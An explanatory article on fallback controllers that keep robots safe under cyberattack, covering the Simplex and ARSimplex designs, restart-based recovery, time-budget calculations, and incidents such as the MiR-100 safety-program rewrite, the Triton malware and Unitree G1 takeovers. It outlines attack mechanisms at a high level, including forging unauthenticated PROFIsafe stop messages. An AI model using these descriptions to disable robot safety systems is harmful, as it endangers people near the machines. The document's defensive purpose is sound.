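# Safe fallback controllers for robots under attack

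## What a fallback controller does, and what an attack changes

A safe fallback controller is a simple, conservative control program that takes over a robot when the main controller, or the data feeding it, becomes untrustworthy. It usually does far less than the program it replaces, and may only make the robot hover, brake, land or drive slowly home. Because it does so little, engineers can check it thoroughly, and the robot's safety then depends on the part they have checked. Engineers first built these controllers to handle bugs and breakdowns, and researchers now want them to handle deliberate attacks too. That is harder, mostly because the original design relies on assumptions that are reasonable for bugs but wrong for attackers.

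### The control loop

A delivery drone's flight software runs in a loop, whose stages are described in the documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure motion, and the drone typically also has satellite positioning and an instrument for measuring height. Most of PX4's motion-sensor drivers take a thousand samples a second and publish a combined reading 250 times a second. An estimator merges the sensor readings into a state estimate, which is the drone's calculated position, speed and attitude (its tilt and heading). A controller compares the estimate with where the drone should be and outputs a correction, such as "tilt forward and add thrust". A mixer turns that correction into a command for each motor. The motors move the drone, the sensors measure the new motion, and the loop repeats.

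Each stage takes the output of the stage before it as true, so one false value can affect every stage. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to all six propellers while still 217 and 183 feet above a test range in Oregon. Faulty readings from the lidar, a laser instrument that measures height, had indicated that the drones were on the ground, according to accident investigators' documents described in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). That account attributed the faulty readings to rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* later reported that the investigators' final report found no rain in the area that day. Whatever the cause, the control software responded correctly to a false input, since stopping the motors is the right thing to do on the ground.

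When Amazon's MK30 drone meets unexpected weather or an obstacle, or when several of its systems fail at once, it performs what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". It switches from forward to vertical flight, scans the ground and looks for a clear spot. Amazon also runs tests in which engineers disable the primary flight computer mid-mission to verify that a backup can bring the drone home. Both fallbacks help only if an onboard system detects the problem in time.

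### The Simplex architecture

The usual way to add a fallback to the control loop is the Simplex architecture. Its main controller runs the robot in normal operation and can be as complex as a neural network, because it doesn't need to be verified. The architecture also has a verified fallback controller and a verified decision module, which determines which controller's commands reach the motors. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the two controllers "advanced" and "baseline", while other authors use "high-performance" and "high-assurance". In all versions, the decision module monitors the robot's state and switches to the fallback when the robot is about to leave the region where it is safe.

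Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting problem. A system has a slow sorting program that has been verified and a fast one that can't be. It runs the fast program but allows it only to rearrange the items. It then checks in one pass whether the result is in order, and uses the slow program if the check fails or the fast one runs late. The system therefore sorts correctly whatever is wrong with the fast program. For robots, there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is "correct", so Sha proposes checking its consequence instead. The system accepts the command if it would leave the robot in a state the fallback can still handle, and otherwise rejects it.

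### Safe set, recoverable set, Lyapunov function

Which states can the fallback handle? Write x for the robot's state, meaning the list of numbers (position, speed and so on) that describes its motion. The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety limit. A common way to write it, used for example by Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues (2022), in *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee*, is with a function h that is positive inside the limits and zero on the edge:

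safe set = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a parcel robot that had to stay within one metre of its planned path on a sidewalk about two metres wide. The function h(x) = 1 − d(x) expresses that limit, where d(x) is the distance from the path in metres.

A robot can be inside the safe set and already doomed. A drone one metre from a wall at full speed has hit nothing yet, and no controller can save it. So the decision module needs a smaller region, the recoverable set, from which the fallback can keep the robot safe from then on:

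recoverable set = { x : if the fallback takes over at x, then h(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every later time t }

A drone flying straight at a wall is recoverable if it can stop before reaching the wall. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a. At 30 metres per second, about the MK30's cruising speed, and an assumed braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 90 metres to stop. It is therefore recoverable at 100 metres from the wall, but at 80 metres it will crash even though it still counts as "safe".

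Most robots don't reduce to one line of physics, and there engineers often look for a Lyapunov function. Picture a marble rolling in a bowl. Friction drains its energy, so it can never climb higher than the level where it started, and it ends up at the bottom. A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like number with the same behaviour. It is zero at the state the controller aims for and positive everywhere else, and along every path towards that state it falls:

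dV/dt < 0

A robot that starts with V(x) ≤ c therefore stays in the region where V(x) ≤ c. If that whole region lies inside the safe set, it belongs to the recoverable set, and we can establish this without simulating every possible path. The condition is necessary because, as Jäger and colleagues point out, a robot can be stable, meaning that it settles back onto its path, and still hit an obstacle on the way.

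Regions found this way are usually smaller than the real recoverable set. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to a pole balanced on a rotating arm, describes this as an advantage because the error is on the safe side. However, the fallback will sometimes interrupt the main controller unnecessarily.

### A design for unreliable software

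*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way for factories and the military to upgrade their control software without fear of breaking it, not as a security measure. It describes a plant that never adopted a proven improvement to its process because the last attempt to change the code had halted production. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority's output. This didn't help with upgrades, because if you upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote discards the improvement, and if you upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

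Their solution was to let the controllers disagree, as long as each kept the physical system within agreed limits. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a computer keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control program while it ran. The bugs could not make the pendulum's control worse than before. Sha later summed up the idea in the title of a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) read the paper as a general method for combining two algorithms so that the pair keeps the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha's favourite real example is the Boeing 777, which had a new and complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller using control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying the aircraft, it is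 supposed to stay within the range that the older laws can handle.

This works only if the fallback does not fail together with the main controller. Sha lists this as a property to verify, requiring that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software. In *RSimplex*, a version of the design that also copes with physical damage, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) assume that software fails only in the main controller, that sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move the robot) do not fail, and that successive physical failures are at least some fixed time apart.

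These assumptions are sensible for bugs and wear. The three-computer version in the 1995 report could even tolerate a saboteur with full administrator rights on one of the machines. But someone who has found a way into one of three similar machines has probably found a way into the others. Niu and colleagues object more generally that an intruder can cause the same failure in several components at once, which fault-tolerant designs assume won't happen. Adding more copies doesn't fix this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that replicated computers remain vulnerable to faults they have in common.

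### What a deliberate attacker changes

Simplex is nevertheless the main basis for recovering robots from attacks in real time, according to *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025). The differences between an attack and a fault therefore matter.

Unlike a bug, an attacker can choose when to strike, and can wait until the drone is flying fast, low and close to an obstacle. In the wall example, an attacker who simply holds the drone on course needs ten seconds to carry it past the point of recovery from 390 metres away, but only half a second from 105 metres. An attacker also has no reason to leave a long gap between attacks. Niu and colleagues model an adversary who breaks in again after the system has recovered, with a gap that depends on the adversary.

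An attack can also affect the fallback through parts it shares with the main controller. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes simulated flights in which a drone had to stay inside a square region, with a safety filter (a component that overrides dangerous commands) running throughout. The attack altered data entering the component that collects the sensor readings. Added noise did not compromise safety, and a small constant shift used up only part of the buffer at the edge. When the attack froze or rescaled a reading, the drone left the region despite the filter, because a filter's ability to enforce a boundary depends on an accurate estimate of the drone's position. The controllers may also share memory. All of PX4's modules run in a single memory space by default, so anything that corrupted one module could also corrupt a fallback added as another.

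Attacks can also be hard to detect. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of how such systems fail, describes false sensor signals shaped to look like ordinary noise, and attacks so precise and intermittent that they are hard to distinguish from disturbances using purely statistical detectors. Under such an attack, the decision module may detect no reason to switch while the robot's actual state drifts out of the recoverable set.

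An attacker can also target the fallback itself. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest example, a demonstration attack on the MiR-100, an industrial transport robot. Robots of this kind carry up to 250 kilograms. The MiR-100's laser scanners feed a dedicated safety controller that cuts power to the motors when something gets too close. The attack used the robot's own Wi-Fi hotspot, which gave direct access to the safety controller. Both had default passwords. The attacker could download the safety program, change it to ignore the scanner inputs, and load it back. The robot would then still detect obstacles but no longer stop for them. The attacker could disable the emergency stop the same way. This is the worst outcome for anyone relying on a fallback, because the protection appears to be in place but does nothing. The manufacturer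 has since fixed the flaw.

### Four points of attack

An attack's location in the control loop matters as much as its sophistication. Bulusu's survey gives an example of an attack at each of the four locations relevant here.

- **Sensors.** In the RockDrone attack, a single acoustic tone makes a drone's gyroscope resonate. The gyroscope then reports a false rate of rotation, the error passes through the estimator into the attitude controller, and the drone loses stability. The attacker never touches the software.
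- **Control software.** Attackers can modify the robot's embedded code, or disturb the processor's supply voltage or clock so that it skips instructions, including safety checks.
- **Commands to the motors.** Many vehicles carry commands over a shared line called a CAN bus. An attacker with access to it can inject false steering or braking commands, after the legitimate controller has done its work.
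- **Communication links.** Here the messages can all be genuine. Delaying or reordering them is enough, because a controller that acts on old positions can destabilise the robot.

The categories overlap (Bulusu lists the CAN bus under networks), but they show how narrow the original remedy of switching controllers is. It works against an attack on the main controller's software. It doesn't help with a disrupted gyroscope that both controllers read, or with forged commands inserted downstream of the controllers, unless the designers have also separated the fallback from the attacked parts.

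### Two costs of switching

Nesti and colleagues warn that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable if the designers don't handle it properly. Jäger and colleagues add that this can happen even when each controller is stable by itself. Their parcel robot therefore has a dwell time, a minimum period under the fallback before the main controller may take over again.

Switching to a fallback also reduces availability, the share of time in which the robot is under its main controller and can do its work. An MK30 that makes a safe contingent landing has protected the people below, but it can't make deliveries until Amazon sends a team to fetch it. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop deliveries. A dwell time makes this kind of attack easier, because someone who can trigger a new switch each time the main controller returns can keep the robot in its fallback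 almost permanently without pushing it outside the safe set.

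## Separating the fallback and the stop command from the attacked parts

A fallback controller needs sensor readings, a processor and a way to command the motors. The designer must first decide which of these can still be trusted once an attack has begun, and that depends on where the attacker got in.

### What remains trustworthy

Sensors have two rows in the table below because losing one kind of sensor is a much smaller problem than losing all of them.

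| Point of attack | What the fallback can still trust | Which fallback is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors: one kind | The other sensors, the processor, the motors | A feedback controller whose state estimate leaves out the attacked sensor |
| Sensors: all that matter | The processor, its clock, the motors, a model of how the robot moves | Open-loop control: a short sequence of commands computed without any readings |
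| Control software | The sensors, the motors, and any processor or memory the intruder can't reach | A feedback controller in an isolated environment |
| Commands to the motors | The sensors and the fallback's own calculations, but not the line that carries its commands | A fallback with its own line to the motors, or a fixed rule inside the motor electronics |
| Communication links | Everything on board | A fallback that needs no outside messages, such as landing or flying home |

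An attack on the communication links leaves more of the robot intact than other attacks do. A drone can still determine its position and fly home without outside instructions, provided that nobody can use the same link to change its home location.

Forged motor commands are harder to deal with. The fallback may compute good commands, but they are useless if they travel on the same line as the attacker's. A second line solves this but requires extra wiring. Alternatively, the electronics that drive each motor could act as the last resort, slowing the motor down when its commands stop or become implausible. That rule has to be crude, since one motor's electronics have no information about what the rest of the robot is doing.

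When an attack disrupts a single sensor, the fallback can often work out the missing quantity from the other sensors. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a recovery system for drones whose inertial sensors (the gyroscopes and accelerometers) are under acoustic or electromagnetic attack. Their estimator reconstructs the drone's attitude from its position, velocity, heading and rotor speeds. A drone accelerates sideways by tilting, so the estimator can infer its tilt from its change in velocity. In level flight the sideways acceleration is g·tan θ, where g is gravity and θ the tilt, so a drone accelerating sideways at 1.7 m/s² is tilted by about ten degrees. However, if the position and velocity come from satellite navigation, an attacker who can also forge satellite signals can defeat the method.

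### When every sensor is suspect

Some attacks leave no usable sensor readings. ARSimplex (short for "attack-resilient Simplex"), a version of the Simplex architecture from the University of Illinois and its partners, has a separate controller for this case. *Against Coordinated Cyber and Physical Attacks*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and colleagues, describes three control modes: the usual main controller, a fallback that still uses feedback, and an "open-loop emergency controller". The system enables the emergency controller when an attack has corrupted all the sensors, or so many that the remaining ones are too few to work out the robot's motion.

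Open-loop control means issuing commands without checking their effect. It works only briefly, because small errors add up and nothing corrects them. If a drone's emergency controller assumes the drone is level when it is tilted by one degree, the drone accelerates sideways at about 0.17 metres per second squared. Starting from rest, it drifts about 2 metres in five seconds and 8.6 metres in ten. The actual drift would be larger, because a drone with several rotors is naturally unstable and the tilt will grow.

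The usefulness of an open-loop fallback therefore depends on the robot. A wheeled robot can probably brake safely without sensor data. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, gives rough ranges for how long each type of robot tolerates corrupted sensors: more than half a second for wheeled robots, 50 to 500 milliseconds for drones, and less than 50 milliseconds for four-legged robots, which have to balance actively with every step. On a walking robot, an open-loop fallback may do little more than affect how the robot falls. Designers of legged robots thus have more reason to protect a minimum set of sensors than to perfect an emergency sequence.

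### ARSimplex: two environments on one processor

Designers have more options against attacks on the control software, and ARSimplex offers the most developed defense against them. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes its core as a "trusted computing base", a small set of components that monitors everything else and acts when it detects a violation. In *VirtualDrone*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2017) built the trusted computing base into a quadcopter with a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap single-board computer with a four-core processor.

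The processor runs two environments. The normal environment contains the full autopilot and whatever else the user wants, such as image processing and networking. It runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that sees only what the real one chooses to show it. The design assumes that an attacker may gain complete control of everything in there, including the operating system. The secure environment runs directly on the real machine and contains:

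- the drivers for the sensors, motors and radio
- the fallback controller
- a monitor that checks the drone's physical behaviour and the normal environment's software, and serves as the decision module
- a filter that inspects the radio messages between the drone and its ground station

The most important decision was to keep the normal environment away from the hardware. Yoon and colleagues rejected letting both environments use the sensors because an attacker could change a sensor's sampling rate, keep it too busy to answer, or reset it while the fallback was waiting for a reading. The compass, for example, needs 10 milliseconds to answer a request, which leaves plenty of time to interfere. So only the secure environment reads the sensors. It passes copies of the raw data to the virtual machine, 200 times a second for the motion sensors and 5 times a second for satellite positioning. The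 virtual machine sends back motor commands 200 times a second, and the monitor can cap them before they reach the motors. An intruder in the normal environment can therefore send false motor commands but can't alter the fallback's sensor readings.

In the harshest test, malicious code in the virtual machine killed the flight controller in mid-air. The monitor detected this by comparing how fast the drone was rotating with how fast it should have been rotating. It did not rely on a heartbeat, a regular signal that the controller is running, because an attacker can imitate one. With no controller to correct the rotation, the difference between the two speeds soon passed the threshold. The motors were uncontrolled for about 300 milliseconds before the fallback took over and stabilised the drone. The drone also recovered when an attacker multiplied one of the controller's settings by 180.

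The same drone flew home in two further tests. In one, an attacker used an identical radio to send the drone a new route. The drone could not distinguish this from a legitimate request, but the ground station received replies to a request it had not sent, and it commanded the secure environment to take over and fly the drone back to its launch point. In the other, an attacker switched off the autopilot's geofence (the software boundary that keeps a drone out of forbidden airspace) and directed the drone into a no-fly zone. A second copy of the geofence in the secure environment detected the violation and brought the drone back.

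The extra software added little overhead. Over three minutes of hovering, the battery drained no faster with it than without it. All the onboard computing together could draw at most 5 watts, while the flights used 114 to 118 watts on average, nearly all of it for the motors. One of the four cores had to be reserved for the virtual machine.

The prototype performed well, but it is weaker than the design. Both environments ran the same open-source autopilot, ArduPilot, so a bug in it could have affected both the main controller and the fallback. Yoon and colleagues used it in the fallback for convenience and write that a real product should have a verified controller there. The secure environment also ran on ordinary Linux, which is far too large to verify in the way that Simplex requires. It has no internet connection and accepts updates only from someone with physical access, but it reads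 every incoming radio message, so a flaw in the message filter would give an attacker a way in. The design does not handle forged satellite signals or other physical manipulation of sensors, so designers would have to add a separate detector for these attacks.

### Isolating a neural network

The same separation suits robots whose main controller is a neural network, which typically depends on a lot of third-party code. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and its Linux system in a "rich" domain. They put everything critical, which included sensing, motor control, communication, the monitor and the fallback, in a "safe" domain on the same chip. They tested this design on the balancing pole described earlier and on a small four-wheeled rover with a camera and a lidar.

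Nesti and colleagues improve on Yoon and colleagues' quadcopter mainly in the layer that separates the two domains. The quadcopter's virtual machine ran on top of Linux, so its isolation was only as secure as Linux. Nesti and colleagues use a "type-1" hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it between the domains. The hypervisor has much less code to attack than Linux, and the safe domain can run its own minimal real-time operating system.

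The hypervisor also divides up processor time and memory traffic. Software on the same chip competes for the cache (a small, fast memory) and for access to main memory, so an intruder who can't touch the fallback can still slow it down by flooding the memory with requests. A stabilising command that arrives late may be as bad as none. The hypervisor therefore gives each domain its own part of the cache and a guaranteed share of memory bandwidth. Wang and colleagues describe a lighter defence against the same attack. They put the main controller in a container, which limits the processor time, memory and memory bandwidth it can use, and leave the fallback outside. However, the container and the fallback share one operating system kernel, so an intruder who takes over the kernel controls both.

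Yoon and colleagues concede that hardware-based separation, such as a second computer, offers stronger security, since attackers have broken out of virtual machines before. Nesti and colleagues object that a second platform adds size, weight and power consumption that some robots can't accommodate. That objection is somewhat convincing for a small drone, but much less so for a machine of 35 kilograms or more walking among people, because the fallback can run on a very modest processor. The quadcopter's fallback, for example, shared a 900-megahertz chip from a hobbyist's board with everything else.

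### What a safety network checks

Besides a fallback that takes over by itself, most industrial robots have a stop command that comes from outside. Pressing a red button or walking through a light beam sends this command, which has its own route to the motors. An attacker can interfere anywhere along that route.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such a route at Siemens for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1 EDU. The robot moved small cubes between two stations in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. If anyone crossed it, a safety controller sent a stop message over industrial Wi-Fi using PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety messages over a network assumed to be unreliable.

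PROFIsafe relies on three checks. A sequence number reveals whether a message is missing, repeated or out of order. The sender also uses a fixed formula to compute a checksum from the message's contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results to detect damage. Finally, a watchdog timer puts the machine in its safe state if no valid message arrives in time. These checks are very good at catching accidental errors. For instance, a randomly garbled message has about one chance in four billion of passing a 32-bit checksum.

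None of the three checks requires the sender to know a secret. Someone on the network who has the checksum formula and the connection's settings can write a message, attach the correct checksum and the next sequence number, and deliver it before the watchdog expires. The receiver will accept it, because the checks establish only that a message arrived undamaged and on time, not who wrote it.

To answer that question, a network needs authentication. Sender and receiver share a secret key K, and the sender adds a tag computed from the key, the sequence number n and the message m:

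tag = MAC(K, n, m)

A MAC (message authentication code) is a function designed so that nobody can produce the right tag for a message without the key, even after seeing many tagged messages. Including n prevents an attacker from recording a genuine "all clear" and replaying it later. Computing the tag takes a little time, and someone has to distribute and protect the keys, which may be the harder part in a factory with hundreds of devices.

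Safety ratings don't account for deliberate attacks on the stop. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which the button and its wiring have 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour and the controller has 5.00 × 10⁻⁹, which together is about one dangerous failure in 19,000 years. The calculation covers only parts that break or wear out.

A forged "stop" makes the robot unavailable, while a forged "all clear" can injure someone. It makes sense to design the commands so that the worst forgery is only a nuisance. Yoon and colleagues did this with their ground station's override, which can only send the drone home, because they accept that an attacker might manage to send it too. A watchdog similarly stops the robot when signals stop arriving, although this also lets anyone with a jammer halt it.

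The command link of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, could both accept an attacker's commands and shut out the operator. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises a Spanish government advisory about version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. An attacker on the local network could also cut off the real operator and prevent them from regaining control, and the advisory listed no fix. Sabouri describes this kind of authentication gap as a general weakness of remotely operated robots, in which authentication at one layer does not automatically extend to the next.

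### When the attacker owns the robot's computer

Authentication protects a message until it arrives. What happens next depends on the computer that receives it.

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes how someone within Bluetooth range could take over a Unitree G1 EDU, the model that Ding and colleagues used. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the record of the flaw from the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, confirms that the attacker needed neither pairing nor a password on firmware up to version 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the attack gave "root", or unrestricted control, on the robot's Locomotion PC. According to Modern Robotics, this computer runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. Laflamme, quoted in Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), warns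 that an intruder could tamper with the movement logic and "disable collision detection and other safety checks" on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

In the Siemens cell, a certified safety controller sends the stop message over Wi-Fi, and it arrives with all its checks intact. The program that receives it runs on the G1's ordinary onboard Linux computer, alongside the balancing software, and passes that software a request to bring the robot to a standstill. An intruder with root access to the computer could discard the request and report back that the robot had stopped while it kept walking. Better cryptography would not help, because the key would be on the same computer.

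Ding and colleagues make no safety claim for the onboard part because its hardware has no safety rating, and they place the unsolved problem where the stop request meets the balancing software. They are concerned with failures rather than attacks, but the same boundary matters for both. In the Siemens reference design, the last step is a pair of switches that cut the power, which no software on the machine can override. A walking humanoid would fall over if it lost power, so its stop has to pass through a working controller. To keep working during an intrusion, that controller needs its own processor between the main computer and the motors, with its own key and its own access to the balance sensors. This amounts to putting the secure environment of ARSimplex on separate hardware.

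The G1 takeover could also spread from a compromised robot to others in range, though Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier Bluetooth flaw that could also spread between robots and affected two of Unitree's humanoids and two of its robot dogs. Safety plans commonly assume that robots fail one at a time and that the others can keep working or get out of the way. An attack that spreads undermines this assumption in a warehouse full of identical robots.

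Unitree closed a gap in its cloud service in July 2026, before the publication, which stopped the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it. Modern Robotics reports that firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, is said to block the remaining steps, although Laflamme has not checked it. But patching alone is a poor basis for a safety argument. Modern Robotics also describes a database of publicly disclosed robot flaws, launched in December 2026 by a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Of its 255 robot-specific entries, 167 could be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. Designers should probably assume that someone will get into the main computer at some point during a robot's life.

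### Triton: an attack on the safety controllers

Attackers can still compromise separate hardware if the route engineers use to program it is insecure. Researchers demonstrated this on the MiR-100 transport robot, and attackers did it at a working petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017.

The plant had Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These controllers are independent of the system that runs the plant, and they monitor pressures and temperatures and shut the process down when these become dangerous. They therefore do the jobs of both a fallback and a decision module. Each contains three processors that check one another. The attackers reached an engineering workstation that staff used to program the safety controllers, and from there loaded malware, now known as Triton, that let them change what the controllers did. A physical key switch on the controllers can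 block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows it.

A US indictment made public in 2022 accused an employee of a Russian government research institute of taking part in the attack. It described malware meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to operate normally. The attempt failed because the malware mistakenly caused a fault in the safety controllers, which shut the plant down twice, and investigators then found the intrusion. The security firm FireEye, which analysed the attack in December 2017, traced a shutdown to a failed comparison between the controllers' redundant processors.

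So the checks against random faults helped here by luck. If the attackers had loaded the same working code into all three processors, the comparison would have found nothing wrong. The key switch would have been a more dependable defence, because software can't turn it. Yoon and colleagues' rule that updates to the secure environment require physical access to the drone serves the same purpose. However, someone then has to visit every robot to fix a bug in its fallback, which is another reason to keep the fallback small enough to need few fixes.

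### What the law and the standards require

European law will make some of this compulsory from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The regulation's safety requirements, in Annex III, address deliberate interference in two places.

Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers have to identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". Hardware that carries signals to such software needs the same protection. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in that software, whether legitimate or not, and be able to show which safety-relevant software it has installed.

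Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where the circumstances and risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". It also requires a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale, which must stay available for five years after each upload.

These rules would clearly cover an attack like the one on the MiR-100, which used default passwords to rewrite the safety program. It is less clear whether a software stop on an ordinary onboard computer would satisfy them. The regulation requires "adequate" protection but leaves the architecture to the manufacturer's risk assessment, so it does not mandate an isolated fallback, a second processor or authenticated stop messages. But after the Bluetooth takeovers of 2025 and 2026, a manufacturer of walking robots would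 find it hard to argue that a wireless attack was not reasonably foreseeable.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers similar ground but is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Its 2025 edition, which has one part for robots and another for the installations around them, added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. Ding and colleagues point out that the standard is written for machines that become safe when they lose power, and that no dedicated standard yet covers how an industrial humanoid must respond to a stop command. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard's rules for a robot arm from the stop button to the power switch, but there is no agreed test for how a humanoid's onboard computer brings it to a stable standstill.

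## Calculating how long an attacker can hold the controls before recovery fails

Even an isolated fallback can take over too late. The robot keeps moving while an attacker controls it, and it eventually leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still recover it. Designers therefore calculate a time budget, which is the longest time an attacker can have control and still be unable to drive the robot out of this set with any commands the motors will accept. This budget has to cover detecting the attack, switching controllers and, in designs that rely on a reboot, restarting the computer.

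### A cart facing a wall

A cart rolls towards a wall at speed v. An attacker accelerates it at rate a for T seconds, and then the fallback takes over and brakes at rate b. During the attack the cart travels vT + aT²/2 and speeds up to v + aT. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + aT)²/(2b), so in total the cart needs this much room:

distance = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The table shows the result for a cart that starts at 1 metre per second and can both accelerate and brake at 2 metres per second squared.

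| Length of attack | Distance during attack | Speed at takeover | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.25 s | 0.3125 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5625 m | 0.875 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 2 m/s | 1 m | 1.75 m |

Half a second of hostile control makes the cart travel seven times as far before it stops, and more than half of that distance is braking. If the wall is 1.5 metres away when the attack starts, the cart is still 0.75 metres from it when the attack ends, but it can no longer stop before hitting the wall.

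To find the budget, fix the distance d to the wall and solve for T. When a and b are equal, this gives:

T = (√(v²/2 + ad) − v) / a

When the cart is 1 metre from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, an attacker can hold the controls for 0.29 seconds before recovery fails. At 2 metres per second, this time limit is zero because the cart needs the whole metre to stop. Since the limit changes with the robot's position and speed, a designer has to either recalculate it as the robot moves or keep the robot where the limit never gets too short.

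Limiting the commands the motors accept also lengthens the budget. If hardware beyond the attacker's reach caps the cart's acceleration at 0.5 metres per second squared but leaves the brakes at full strength, the budget at 1 metre rises from 0.29 to 0.53 seconds.

### Reachable sets and level sets

The worst attack on the cart is obviously full acceleration. For a drone it is much less obvious, since the most damaging command depends on how the drone is already tilting and turning. Designers therefore don't guess the attack. They calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in after a given time under any permitted commands. After a quarter of a second, the cart's reachable set contains speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second and distances travelled from 0.19 to 0.31 metres. The budget is the largest T that meets two requirements:

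- every state the robot can reach at any time up to T lies in the safe set
- every state it can reach at exactly T lies in the recoverable set

The recoverable set is the harder part, because it concerns everything that happens after the takeover and nobody can calculate reachable sets for an infinite time. A Lyapunov function solves this problem. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, start from a linear model of the machine, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u stands for the motor commands. Their fallback computes its commands as u = Kx. An optimisation program chooses the matrix K together with a second matrix P, which defines the Lyapunov function:

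V(x) = xᵀPx

V(x) is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the numbers in x, so the states with V(x) < 1 form an ellipsoid. The program ensures that the ellipsoid fits inside the safety limits and that V falls whenever the fallback is in control. The ellipsoid is therefore part of the recoverable set. Checking whether a state lies in the ellipsoid takes only a few multiplications, which even a slow processor can do in every control cycle.

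### Restarting before the attacker can do damage

Abdi and colleagues use the time budget in a design that needs no attack detector. Whether or not there is an attacker, it restarts the computer from a clean copy of its software before an attacker could have done irreparable harm. ARSimplex runs the fallback in a different environment from the attacker, whereas this design separates them in time on the same processor, by running the fallback only while nobody can reach it from outside.

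The system repeats the following cycle:

1. The computer reboots and loads its software from read-only memory. Its network and debugging ports stay off, so it can communicate only with its sensors and motors.
2. The fallback controls the robot while a second program looks for a safe time for the next restart. Abdi and colleagues call this period the secure execution interval.
3. If the program finds a safe time, it sends it to a separate timer. The ports then open and the main controller takes over. If the robot is too close to the edge for any time to be safe, the interval continues and the fallback moves the robot further inside.
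4. When the time is up, the timer resets the computer.

The timer is a small microcontroller wired to the main processor's reset pin. After each restart it accepts one value and ignores everything else until the next restart, so even an intruder with full control of the main computer can't postpone the reset.

How does the program know that a restart time is safe? Let δ be the time for which the main controller will run and R the time the reboot takes. An attacker may affect the robot for δ + R, because the motors keep executing the last command they received while the computer reboots. The safety theorem has three conditions:

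1. No sequence of commands can take the robot out of the safe set within δ + R.
2. From every state the robot could then be in, the fallback keeps it in the safe set for a further recovery time.
3. At the end of the recovery time, the robot is inside the ellipsoid.

Together these conditions keep the robot safe at all times. It is safe until the reboot ends, whatever the attacker does. The fallback then keeps it safe during the recovery time, and after that the Lyapunov function guarantees safety indefinitely. In the cart example, with the wall 1.5 metres away and δ + R equal to half a second, condition 1 holds because the cart travels only 0.75 metres in that time, but condition 2 fails because the cart needs another metre to brake.

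The theorem includes a recovery time after the reboot so that the fallback has a chance to bring the robot into the ellipsoid from outside. Requiring the robot to be inside as soon as the reboot ends would be simpler, but it would rule out many safe restart times because the ellipsoid is smaller than the real recoverable set.

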